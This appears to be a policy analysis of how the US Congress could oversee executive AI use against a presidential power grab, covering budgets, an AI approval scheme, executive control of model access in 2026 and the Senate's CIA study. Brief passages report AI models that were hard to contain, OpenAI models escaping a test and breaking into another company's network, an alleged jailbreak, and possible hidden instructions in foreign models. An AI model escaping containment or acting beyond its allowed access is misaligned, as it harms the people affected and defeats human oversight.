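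By mid-November Congress had granted none of these sums. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not publish the text of its bill to fund the legislative branch until 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The House committee's version, approved in May, would give the Library $23 million more than in 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. But the Library had asked for $23.9 million more just to cover pay and higher prices, so the House bill leaves little room for a new platform unless the Library cuts something else. The acting Librarian warned in *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request* (Newlen, 2026) that the plan for bill summaries would very likely be obsolete if work did not start in fiscal 2027.

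The executive can spend far more on AI. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The five congressional requests total about a twentieth of the maximum value of one such contract. The department may spend much less than the maximum, and much of the work concerns military tasks that Congress doesn't need to copy. Civilian agencies can get some AI services for $1 a year or less under special agreements. FedScoop could not tell whether Congress had received similar terms.

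Congress could afford much more than it has spent. The House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) would allow $7.3 billion for the legislative branch, and the five requests amount to about 0.14 percent of that. The president also has little control over Congress's own budget request. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law requires the president to include it in the federal budget unchanged.

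None of the five requests was for strategic analysis, although starting it would cost little. Five analysts at the Congressional Budget Office's average cost per employee would cost about $1.4 million a year, and forecasts on 200 questions a week at $8 each would add $83,000. Together, that is roughly half of what the Senate wants for chatbot licences. So far Congress has bought AI mainly to help its staff do their existing jobs faster, and those jobs do not include watching for a self-coup.

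### O'Keefe's approval scheme

O'Keefe's proposal is in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026). Like Forethought, O'Keefe worries that AI could remove the restraint that human officials place on a president. An AI system need not fear prosecution, care about its reputation or have a crisis of conscience, and one system could eventually do the work of a whole department.

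Under the Constitution, the Senate must confirm the president's most senior appointments, but vetting every junior official too would leave it no time for anything else. O'Keefe argues that when an AI system runs most of a department, its design matters at least as much as who heads the department, so Congress should have to approve the most dangerous systems one at a time.

Congress would first pass a law listing the government functions most open to abuse, which O'Keefe calls Protected Use Cases. Candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military inside the country. The law would ban AI from these functions by default. O'Keefe compares the law to the Posse Comitatus Act, which generally bars the regular military from enforcing domestic law unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it.

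The law would also contain exceptions. Agencies could use some kinds of narrow AI, which handle a limited task and are unlikely to replace many officials. They could develop and test prototypes freely, with a generous budget so that suppliers would take part despite the risk of rejection. The many agencies whose work has nothing to do with policing or intelligence could be entirely exempt.

Once a system was ready, the president would send Congress a report on the underlying models, the safeguards, the test results, the people who could use it and the permitted purposes. The two branches would negotiate, and Congress would vote on an ordinary bill approving that system alone. The bill could set an expiry date, require regular reports, or cancel the approval if an agency dropped a safeguard. It could also allow security updates in advance while forbidding riskier new uses. Officials who wilfully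 broke the ban, and suppliers who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

O'Keefe also wants government AI systems built to follow the law, but accepts that they could still exploit loopholes. Congress cannot write a general definition of good character for AI, but O'Keefe thinks it could judge whether a particular system has good character, as senators do with a nominee. However, an agency can alter a system after its approval in ways that nobody can alter a confirmed official, so the limits on later changes matter as much as the original examination.

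### How the research office would test a system

Legislators would need expert help to judge a proposal of this kind. O'Keefe suggests a Congressional AI Research Office that belongs to Congress alone, so that legislators do not have to rely on the executive's experts. Each party would have its own staff, with more money for the majority and firm protection for the minority's share. A shared nonpartisan group would handle less political work. The office would have secure computers and staff with security clearances to examine classified systems, and a place where members could try prototypes. It would check the executive's test results and sometimes run its own tests. Its technical staff would resemble those of the old Office of Technology Assessment, but they would study particular systems before Congress votes on them.

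One of O'Keefe's examples shows why this would be useful. An AI system combines information that agencies already hold lawfully, such as purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications. It looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information, and decides whether to recommend a prosecution. It would probably find thousands of real crimes. But a malicious government could use it to investigate its opponents and ignore its friends, and a defendant would find it very hard to prove this in court.

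The office could begin by creating 5,000 pairs of fictional people who differ only in their party registration. If the system flagged 200 from one party and 300 from the other, the gap would be far too large to be due to chance, and Congress could demand a correction. An even result would be reassuring but not enough, because officials could still run a fair system on a list of names chosen unfairly. Congress might insist that the system log every search and that staff from both parties can read the log.

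Legislators could also treat a president's objections during the negotiations as a warning. A president might accept limits on who uses the system and how long it keeps data, but refuse to let the minority see whose names officials had searched. There could be a good reason for refusing, such as protecting people who turn out to be innocent, but legislators would know to study that part of the system more closely.

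### What anticipating a power grab would also need

The office would study AI systems that the executive wants to use, so it would never see many of the steps towards a self-coup. In South Korea, the early signs were appointments, talk of "anti-state forces" and drone flights over Pyongyang. A scheme that required approval for AI in policing would have covered none of them, so the office would also have to follow events that don't involve AI.

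An engineer who can tell whether a model has hidden flaws may know little about who commands the police in the capital or how an election commission replaces its chair, so the office would also have to hire lawyers who know emergency powers, former officials and people with a good forecasting record. These staff would need permission to start an inquiry without waiting for the president to submit anything, and an arrangement with legislative leaders about what happens after a warning.

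Even so, the proposed office would be a good place for a small strategy team. It would already have secure computers, cleared staff and people who could spot errors in the team's own AI tools. Reports on approved systems would also show changes in how the executive used them, such as a sudden rise in searches just before an election. For other public records, the team could use something like the tool Caputo proposes for searching very large files.

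Having separate party staffs would help more with this work than with technical testing, where both teams would run the same system and ought to get the same numbers. The minority's analysts could raise a suspicion early, and the shared staff could then check the facts, as a party and a neutral office might have done in South Korea.

Combining the two jobs could make the executive less cooperative, because a president would have a better excuse for withholding a system's technical details from an office that also studied how to resist the president. To reduce this problem, the strategy team could keep separate files and have no automatic access to the executive's confidential submissions. The strategy team would learn less, but the technical staff would be more likely to get the information they need to judge a system.

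### Gridlock

O'Keefe expects critics to say that an unpopular and badly divided Congress should not take on more technical decisions. O'Keefe replies that the AI transformation of the executive would be disastrous without much stronger congressional oversight, and that Congress has managed details before. Early Congresses decided the exact number of troops and even their daily rations. This is a fair case for giving Congress a say, but it doesn't show that today's Congress would decide well or in time.

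Under O'Keefe's scheme, failing to decide has the same effect as refusing. Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so 41 senators could block an approval that a majority in both chambers supported. That would be a strong protection against a dangerous system, but it would also let a few senators delay a useful one, such as a fraud-detection tool, to win an unrelated concession.

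The number of approvals also matters because Congress passes few laws. The act that funded Congress for fiscal 2026, which became law on 12 November 2025, was only the 37th law of a Congress that had begun in January. If the executive submitted 20 systems a year, approving each in a separate bill would make up a large share of all the laws Congress passes. Congress could instead add the approvals to the annual defence bill, which passes reliably, but that bill attracts hundreds of amendments, so a weak safeguard could easily go unnoticed in it.

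AI models also change faster than Congress legislates. An agency might want to replace the model inside an approved system after six months, and the new model can behave differently. Congress could not let its research office approve the replacement, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can generally change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a bill and presenting it to the president. Congress could instead list tests in the original approval that any replacement must pass, and require the agency to run them and give the results to the office. This would be quicker, but a new model might pass every test and still have a fault that nobody had thought to test for.

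A short list of Protected Use Cases would ease most of these difficulties. Congress could start with systems that decide whom to investigate or prosecute and systems that direct troops inside the country, and leave the rest to ordinary oversight. The ban would then cover the uses most helpful to a power grab, and the executive could keep adopting AI elsewhere.

### The president's veto

The veto matters most when Congress first passes the ban, because the law would limit the president. A president who hoped to use AI against opponents would have a strong reason to veto it, and Congress would then need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Congress might do better to attach the ban to a large spending or defence bill, since the president cannot veto one part of a bill and sign the rest.

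Once the ban was in force, the veto would be much less useful to the president, because vetoing an approval over its safeguards would leave the president with no approval at all. This is the main advantage of O'Keefe's design over a law that lets the executive use any system until Congress objects, because Congress would not need to gather votes against a system it distrusted.

That advantage disappears after an approval passes, unless the approval expires. To withdraw permission early, Congress would have to pass another law, which the president could veto. Thirty-four loyal senators would then be enough to sustain the veto and keep the system running. If the approval lasted only two years, the president would have to win a new vote in both chambers. O'Keefe suggests expiry dates for particularly risky cases, but requiring them for every Protected Use Case would be safer.

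Enforcement would still depend partly on the executive. Federal prosecutors answer to the president, who can also pardon people convicted of federal crimes. O'Keefe models the penalties on the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not approved. Prosecutors appear never to have charged anyone under that act. The threat of prosecution might worry suppliers more than officials. The usual time limit for federal prosecutions is five years, so a company that helped to break the ban could face charges under the next president unless it had been pardoned. Its lawyers would therefore have good reason to advise against helping.

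### A majority loyal to the president

The approval scheme would offer little protection if the president's party controlled Congress and trusted the president completely. The majority could approve every system with weak conditions, or repeal the ban. Even an independent majority might give way in a crisis. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, less than seven weeks after the attacks of September 2001. A president would probably find it easiest to get an AI surveillance system approved just after an attack.

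The House spending bill for 2027 shows how a majority can weaken Congress's means of enforcement. It would bar the Government Accountability Office from suing the executive for illegally withholding money unless both chambers first passed a resolution allowing the suit. A majority loyal to the president could then prevent a lawsuit by doing nothing, though members may believe that Congress as a whole should decide on such a serious step. In May the House committee voted 34 to 28 against an amendment to remove the restriction.

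A research office could still help the minority. If it had 60 staff, with 20 shared and the other 40 divided two to one between the parties, the minority would have about 13 people of its own. That is enough to examine several important systems each year, check the majority's claims and publish an analysis of anything unclassified. But they could not compel the executive to hand over documents, so the majority could limit what they learned. The law should give both parties' staff every report that the executive submits, without the majority's permission.

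The plan also leaves unclear what would happen if different parties controlled the two chambers. Each party would be the majority in one and the minority in the other, so both could claim the larger budget. The simplest solution would be to split the budget equally whenever control is divided. Splitting it equally at all times would protect the minority better, but the majority would be less willing to vote for an equal split.

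### Hiring

O'Keefe does not propose a budget for the office. At the Congressional Budget Office's average cost of $273,000 per employee, 60 people would cost about $16 million a year, excluding any special computing equipment. Congress could easily afford that, but the office would have difficulty competing on salary with AI companies, which can pay an experienced researcher more than $500,000 a year. The $273,000 has to cover benefits, technology and overheads as well as salary.

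Congress would not need to match the companies' pay for every post. Many lawyers, auditors and security specialists already accept lower pay to work there, and some researchers would take a large pay cut for two or three years to examine systems that few outsiders see. A few highly paid specialists could lead the tests, and the rest of the staff could be trained on the job. This team could probably judge the executive's evidence, though not repeat all of its experiments.

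Staff on short contracts have a conflict of interest if they expect to return to a company whose product they are reviewing. The office could bar them from reviewing systems built by their former or likely future employers, but only a few companies build frontier models, so this might leave nobody qualified to review some models. It would be better to have permanent staff make the final assessment and to publish the interests of everyone who contributed. Splitting 60 people into three groups makes the shortage of qualified reviewers worse. The parties should therefore share most of the technical specialists, while their own staff concentrate on law, strategy and questions for hearings.

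### The next Congress

Republicans, the president's party, controlled both chambers in 2025 and 2026. The Congress elected in November 2026 takes office on 3 January 2027, and bills left unfinished by then lapse, including the 2027 spending bill. The party balance in each chamber will affect which parts of O'Keefe's plan are realistic.

An opposition majority in the House could create a research office without the Senate or the president. Similarly, in January 2019 a new Democratic majority used its opening rules to create an office that advises on working with whistleblowers. Wilson cites that office as a model for the proposed technology office. A House research office could analyse public information about the executive's AI systems, hire a small strategy team and help committees write subpoenas. Banning the executive from using an AI system would still require a law.

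An opposition majority in the Senate could also refuse to confirm senior officials until the executive explained how it planned to use AI. If the opposition won both chambers, it could put the ban into a spending bill, but it would almost certainly lack the votes to override a veto. If the president's party kept both, the most the opposition could get might be guaranteed access for minority staff and small, uncontroversial steps such as faster approval of tools.

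The parties' interests will also change with the presidency. An opposition that wants strict limits in 2027 may find them inconvenient if it wins the White House in 2028, and the current president's supporters may then come to want them. Congress could use this uncertainty by passing the ban in 2027 to take effect on 20 January 2029, when the next president takes office. Neither party could be sure whom the ban would restrain, so bipartisan agreement would be easier and a veto perhaps less likely. But this would leave two years without a ban, which might be too long given Davidson's warning that the danger could appear and be settled within a single term. Congress could at least open the research office in the meantime, since its staff would need that time to learn the work.

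## Executive control over access to advanced models in 2026

An oversight body could lose its AI system overnight if the executive stopped the supplier from providing it. Three events in 2026 showed how this might happen in the United States. In February, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On 2 June he signed an order inviting developers to give the government their most capable new models before other customers. Ten days later, a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone. The administration gave security reasons each time. It did not direct any of these measures at Congress or the courts, but both could have lost access.

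### The ban on Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In August 2025 the company agreed to offer it to all three branches of government for $1 per agency for up to a year. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the executive's buying, negotiated the price. According to GSA (2025), Congress and the courts could approve the offer and take it up through their own contracts. It is unclear whether either did.

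The deal ended after about six months in a dispute described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From autumn 2025 the Defense Department wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

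Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave departments that relied on it heavily six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day. GSA removed it from USAi, a platform where agencies try out AI models, and from GSA's main purchasing list, which state and local governments also use. According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), GSA also ended the three-branch deal, so an order to executive agencies led to the cancellation of an offer to Congress and the courts.

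Losing the offer would have cost Congress money but not access, because it could still buy Claude at the normal price. If that were $30 a month per person, licences for 6,000 House staff would cost about $2.2 million a year. Hegseth's rule for military contractors was more dangerous. Anthropic sells Claude partly through cloud companies such as Amazon, which also works for the military. Read literally, the rule would have made Amazon choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. A House office that used Claude through Amazon could then have lost it without anyone giving Congress an order. (The Senate had left Claude off its own list of approved tools.)

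A hurried change of supplier can also leave an agency with a model whose information is out of date. TechRadar's *Anthropic's Claude models are no longer available* reports that the State Department moved its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which left it with information only up to May 2024, before that November's presidential election. Unless the chatbot could search the news, an analyst who used it to track appointments would have to supply almost all the background.

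### The Pentagon's reasons and the rulings

The Defense Department's main argument was that it could not depend on a supplier that might interfere with lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also told the court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department call them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction, and that one executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department on similar grounds, arguing that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Such uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, especially during a war.

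Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, and GSA restored Claude to its platforms. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers but found little support for the fear of sabotage. Anthropic's uncontradicted evidence showed that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

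The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other law, upholding the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law describes (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

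Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

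For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of defence work, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban. Congress and the courts can therefore buy Claude, though the ruling protects them only indirectly. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had no power to tell agencies to stop using a product. The government lost largely because Trump's and Hegseth's angry online posts became evidence of their motive. A company would find retaliation much harder to prove if a more careful president cited only a security concern.

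Hegseth notified congressional committees of the designation by letter, as the law required. The law allows a designation only if no milder measure is reasonably available, but his letters did not describe which milder measures the department had considered. A committee that depended on Claude would have learned that it might lose the model, but not whether the decision was sound.

Suppliers also have strong commercial reasons to avoid a quarrel with the executive. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Its defence contract alone was worth up to $100 million a year, about 36 times what the Senate requested for all its chatbot licences. If a president quietly asked a supplier to stop helping a troublesome committee, the supplier could lose far more money by refusing than by giving up the committee's business. Anthropic's refusal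 in February shows that some companies will accept such a loss, but Hegseth told the company that the department's other suppliers had never raised the same concerns.

### First use of new models

The executive can also gain an advantage by getting new models before everyone else. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, developers of "covered frontier models" may give "the Federal Government" access for up to 30 days before they release the models to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, based on whether their hacking ability passes a threshold in a classified test.

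In ordinary English, "the federal government" includes Congress and the courts, but the order mentions neither and sets out no way for them to take part. The officials who design and run the scheme all belong to the executive, and include the Treasury secretary, the NSA's director and the White House chief of staff. A separate clause on access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate, applies to executive agencies, state and local governments, and organisations that run essential services, such as small banks and rural hospitals. Congress and the courts could ask to become trusted partners, but developers and the executive choose those partners together.

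The order has a sensible purpose. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help criminals and spies, so the people who defend important networks need time to find and repair those weaknesses before the model becomes widely available. Congress and the courts also have networks to defend, as the theft of the Congressional Budget Office's emails showed, so by the order's own reasoning their security staff belong on the list. A president could make this small change alone, and it would be hard to oppose on security grounds.

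This access would not be enough for strategic analysis, because security staff would be using it to test networks. But a model that is unusually good at hacking will probably be good at other difficult work too, so the executive's early access could help its lawyers and planners as well as its security teams. If developers released four covered models a year and the executive used the full 30 days each time, it would have a model the trusted partners lacked for about a third of the year, and the public would wait even longer.

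The order allows developers to set conditions on use, so they could limit officials to security tests. Nobody outside the executive and the company could check whether officials followed those conditions. The administration also wants wider use of these models in national security work. A presidential memorandum issued three days after the order tells the security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

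Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system. The Congressional Research Service notes that the arrangement will miss some models if major developers decline. But developers may feel they have little choice. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

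JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports the opposite complaint from Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, who objects that companies can still release powerful models without a meaningful review. He may be right, but the scheme could still give the executive first use of the models that companies do submit.

### The June shutdown

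Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the second week of June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from using them. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026).

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. It also asked Amazon to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reports.

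The government was concerned about an alleged way to "jailbreak" the models, or get past their safety restrictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026). With models this capable, that concern could justify acting before anyone had established all the facts. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all releases of new frontier models.

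The two sides negotiated in private. On 26 June the department let a defined group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls completely, 18 days after imposing them. OpenAI limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after discussions with the administration. These dates come from a letter five Democratic senators sent to the administration on 3 August (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

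The senators accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns, but criticised its process as opaque and unpredictable. Their nine questions covered the standards for restricting a model, the legal powers for doing so and how a company could appeal. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days of receipt, so by early September, but as members of the minority party they could not compel one.

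A committee would have lost little in June, because the models were only days old and older versions of Claude still worked. The same directive would do more harm if it covered a model the committee had used for half a year. Eighteen days is also a long time in an emergency. In South Korea, the president declared martial law and announced less than six hours later that he would lift it.

Congress could have avoided the shutdown with some preparation. The directive still allowed Americans to use the models, so a separate service for staff whose citizenship Congress had already verified would have complied. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A legislature could include such checks in its next contract at little cost.

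The senators also asked about changes to models that the administration had requested from developers, formally or informally, including under threat of export controls. An overseer might never notice such changes. A president could use this pressure to have a developer remove a dangerous capability, which may be wise, but it could also produce a model that refuses to discuss how a president might misuse emergency powers, or discusses it too vaguely to be useful.

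An oversight committee could check for this by keeping 100 test questions about past and invented power grabs and running them after every update. If the model answered 95 usefully in March but only 60 in April, the committee should ask the supplier why. The cause might be an innocent change to the safety restrictions, but the committee would still need another model in the meantime.

### Models that nobody can buy

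A committee that buys the best model on the market may still have a much weaker one than AI companies have internally. In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than those they sell. These models have been hard to contain or control in tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Doing so would widen the gap.

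For now, the companies' own employees have the clearest advantage. The executive could gain one if a company shared an internal model under Executive Order 14409, or if a president carried out Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act. Congress has no comparable power it can use quickly and without the president. It would have to pass a law or have a committee subpoena the company, which could fight the subpoena in court.

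Forethought's rule that overseers should have the same access as the head of state therefore has to cover unreleased models. A few cleared staff could use such a model on isolated computers, under the same precautions as the executive's testers, because giving every legislator a model that its makers consider unsafe would be reckless. If the executive has no access either, Congress has little reason to demand access for strategic analysis, though it may want to know what the model can do.

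### Remedies

No single remedy removes the dependence on the executive. The costs in the table are rough estimates for the US Congress.

| Remedy | Yearly cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A second commercial supplier | $83,000 for 200 forecasts a week | One order could restrict every American supplier |
| A legal right of access | $550,000 for two lawyers | The president can veto the law, and courts need time to enforce it |
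| Publicly owned computing | $30 million for 1,000 AI chips | It still needs a model to run |
| An open-weight model run in-house | $1 million | The best ones are Chinese and some months behind |

A second supplier would have solved the problem in February, when only Anthropic was affected, and State Department staff could have moved to a current model they had already tested. It would have helped less on 26 June, when both Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models were under restrictions. A foreign company is harder for a president to influence, but a committee would be reluctant to send it confidential questions.

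Congress could also ask for its own installation of a model, as the Pentagon already has. The California court found that Anthropic cannot see what the Defense Department asks Claude, and that an installed model stays the same until someone replaces it. A committee with its own installation could keep using it after the supplier had stopped serving other customers. If a cloud company with military contracts hosted the installation, the executive could pressure that company. Running the model on Congress's own computers would be safer, though a developer might refuse to give up control of a frontier model's files.

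A legal right of access could address both early access and sudden bans. Congress could bar agencies from spending money to use an unreleased model unless the developer had offered it on the same day to one office in Congress and one in the judiciary. This would avoid ordering companies to hand anything over. The law could also exempt verified legislative and judicial staff from any restriction on a released model that a court had not approved, and protect suppliers from punishment for serving them. A president would probably object, so Congress might have to attach these rules to a large spending bill.

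Enforcing the right would take time. Lin suspended the ban on Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, which is quick for a court. At that speed, a committee that sued on the first day of the June shutdown would have regained access one day before the shutdown ended. The law would do more to make officials hesitate than to help a committee during a crisis.

Publicly owned servers would let Congress and the courts run models for all their staff. The $30 million estimate is based on 125 eight-chip servers at $500,000 each, replaced every four years, plus maintenance, electricity and 20 employees. That is far too little computing power to train a frontier model, so Congress would still need a model trained by someone else.

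Access also depends on who runs the computers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has some of the government's most powerful machines, but it belongs to the Energy Department. In early March, the department's nuclear security agency, which oversees the laboratory, told teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude. For similar reasons, O'Keefe warns Congress against depending on executive bodies such as USAi for information about AI. A computing centre owned by Congress would avoid this problem, but it would be far more than a small analysis team needs.

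### The cost of running an open-weight model

One committee or a small research office could run its own model for about $1 million a year. The estimate assumes a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its answers), about the size of some of the largest open-weight models of 2025. At one byte per parameter, the model needs 1,000 gigabytes of fast memory. A server with eight 192-gigabyte chips has 1,536 gigabytes, which leaves room for the documents the model is reading.

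| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers, one of them a spare | $500,000 each, replaced every four years | $250,000 |
| Maintenance and a secure room | 10 percent of the servers' price | $100,000 |
| Electricity and cooling | 40 kilowatts all year at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour | $42,000 |
| Two engineers | The Congressional Budget Office's average cost per employee | $546,000 |
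| Outside security tests | Two new models a year at $50,000 each | $100,000 |
| Total | | $1,038,000 |

This is about twice the cost of the reserve system in the British estimate, mainly because American staff cost more and the system includes a spare server. Engineers account for more than half the total, so several committees could share the system at little extra cost. A model with two trillion parameters would need both servers, and adding two more as spares would cost about $390,000 more a year.

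One server should be fast enough for routine work. If each forecast requires the model to generate 300,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the server produces 2,000 tokens a second across all users, the 200 weekly forecasts would take a little over eight hours and could run overnight.

A committee could read orders and compare statutes almost as well with a model some months behind the frontier. The lag would matter more in a contest with a president's advisers who had the newest models, especially if they also had models the companies had not released. A reserve system would let the committee keep working during a ban, but would not give it analytical capability equal to the executive's.

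The best models are Chinese, which is a more awkward problem. The senators' letter lists censorship and espionage among the risks of relying on them. Keeping the computers off the internet would stop a model from sending a committee's questions to anyone, but it would not remove biases or hidden instructions from the model, and no test is certain to find them. For example, a Chinese developer might have trained its model to exaggerate American political crises. The committee could compare the Chinese model's answers with an American model's while both were available, and have a person investigate large differences.

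A president could also tell voters that Congress had used Chinese AI to accuse the president of planning a coup. That attack might be effective even if the analysis was sound. American and European developers publish open-weight models too, and a committee might reasonably accept a weaker one to avoid the attack. It could reserve a Chinese model for technical jobs that other models refuse. The senators give an example from July, when OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into another company's network. That company had to use a Chinese model to investigate the breach because American models' refusals hindered the investigation.

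The committee should download whichever model it chooses in advance. If the executive later forbade American companies to host or supply the model, the copy on Congress's computers would still work. The committee would have to supply current laws and news, since the model's knowledge would stop at the date of its training. The committee should also work entirely from the reserve system for one day every three months, so that staff find any missing documents or broken connections before they have to rely on it.

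## Secret information: the Senate Intelligence Committee and the CIA, 2009 to 2014

An oversight body that runs its own model on its own computers still needs evidence to analyse, and the best evidence of a power grab will usually be secret. The most thorough attempt by American legislators to analyse an agency's secrets is probably the Senate Intelligence Committee's study of how the CIA held and interrogated terrorism suspects after the September 2001 attacks. It took almost six years and cost about $40 million. The committee's staff worked on computers the CIA owned, with documents the CIA had screened, and in January 2014 CIA employees searched the staff's files.

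### The reading room in Virginia

For the programme's first four years, the CIA told only the committee's leaders about it. By the time it briefed the other members, in September 2006, 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered its custody, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). Senator Bob Graham, then the committee's chairman, asked for more information in 2002. The CIA did not reply, and noted internally that he would leave the committee the following January. AI analysis could not have helped the other members in those years, because they did not know about the programme.

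In December 2007 The New York Times reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of some early interrogations. The agency offered the committee its written cables instead, and two staff members spent nights and weekends reading thousands of them. They found conditions far harsher than the CIA had described (Feinstein 2014, *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*). On 5 March 2009 the committee, newly chaired by Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, voted 14 to 1 for a full review.

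The committee wanted the documents in its own offices, as in earlier investigations, but the CIA insisted on providing them in a building it leased in northern Virginia. In letters in June 2009, the committee asked for a network drive that nobody at the CIA could open except technicians, who were not to share what they saw. The CIA's director, Leon Panetta, replied that the agency's staff on the project also needed access, to load and organise documents. The two sides never signed a final agreement.

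The CIA made a real concession by letting the staff read unredacted files, including the true names of its officers and the locations of its secret prisons, though it agreed only after the committee threatened a subpoena (CIA, *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board*, 2015). A leak of such files could have got people killed, so the agency had good reason to want them in a building it controlled.

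Outside contractors working for the CIA read each page, often several times, before the committee's staff saw it. They looked for irrelevant material and for anything the president might withhold under executive privilege, which protects confidential advice. The staff eventually received about 6.2 million pages, without an index. They asked for a search tool, and the CIA installed one.

The committee's Republicans withdrew from the study in September 2009, shortly after the Justice Department widened a criminal inquiry into the interrogations. They argued that no CIA employee would risk prosecution by answering the committee's questions. The CIA refused to make its employees appear, and the committee acknowledges that its staff had to rely on documents and on earlier interviews by the agency's inspector general. The committee's minority later called the study an "interpretation of documents".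 That fairly described its main weakness, though the committee could not easily have avoided it.

### Missing files and a search

In May 2010 the staff noticed that some documents were missing from the network. CIA officials first denied removing them, then blamed the technicians, and then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. Feinstein put the number at about 920. The CIA's accountability board counted 926 and said the agency had released them by mistake before checking them for privilege. The CIA apologised and put most of them back after a White House review.

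The staff had meanwhile found drafts of an internal CIA review, prepared for Panetta, that acknowledged serious wrongdoing. Most of the drafts later disappeared from the network too. In its official response to the study in June 2013, the CIA disputed findings that its own internal review had accepted. The staff then blacked out sensitive names and places in a printed part of the review and took it to a safe in the Senate.

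The CIA regarded the review as privileged and suspected that the staff had obtained it improperly. Between 9 and 12 January 2014, two of its lawyers had three technicians look through the committee's drive. The director, John Brennan, ordered the search to stop on 14 January, but the CIA's security office then searched the staff's emails by keyword and read some of them. In February the CIA's acting general counsel reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. He had been the chief lawyer of the unit that ran the detention programme, and his name appears in the study more than 1,600 times. Feinstein called his report a potential effort to intimidate her staff.

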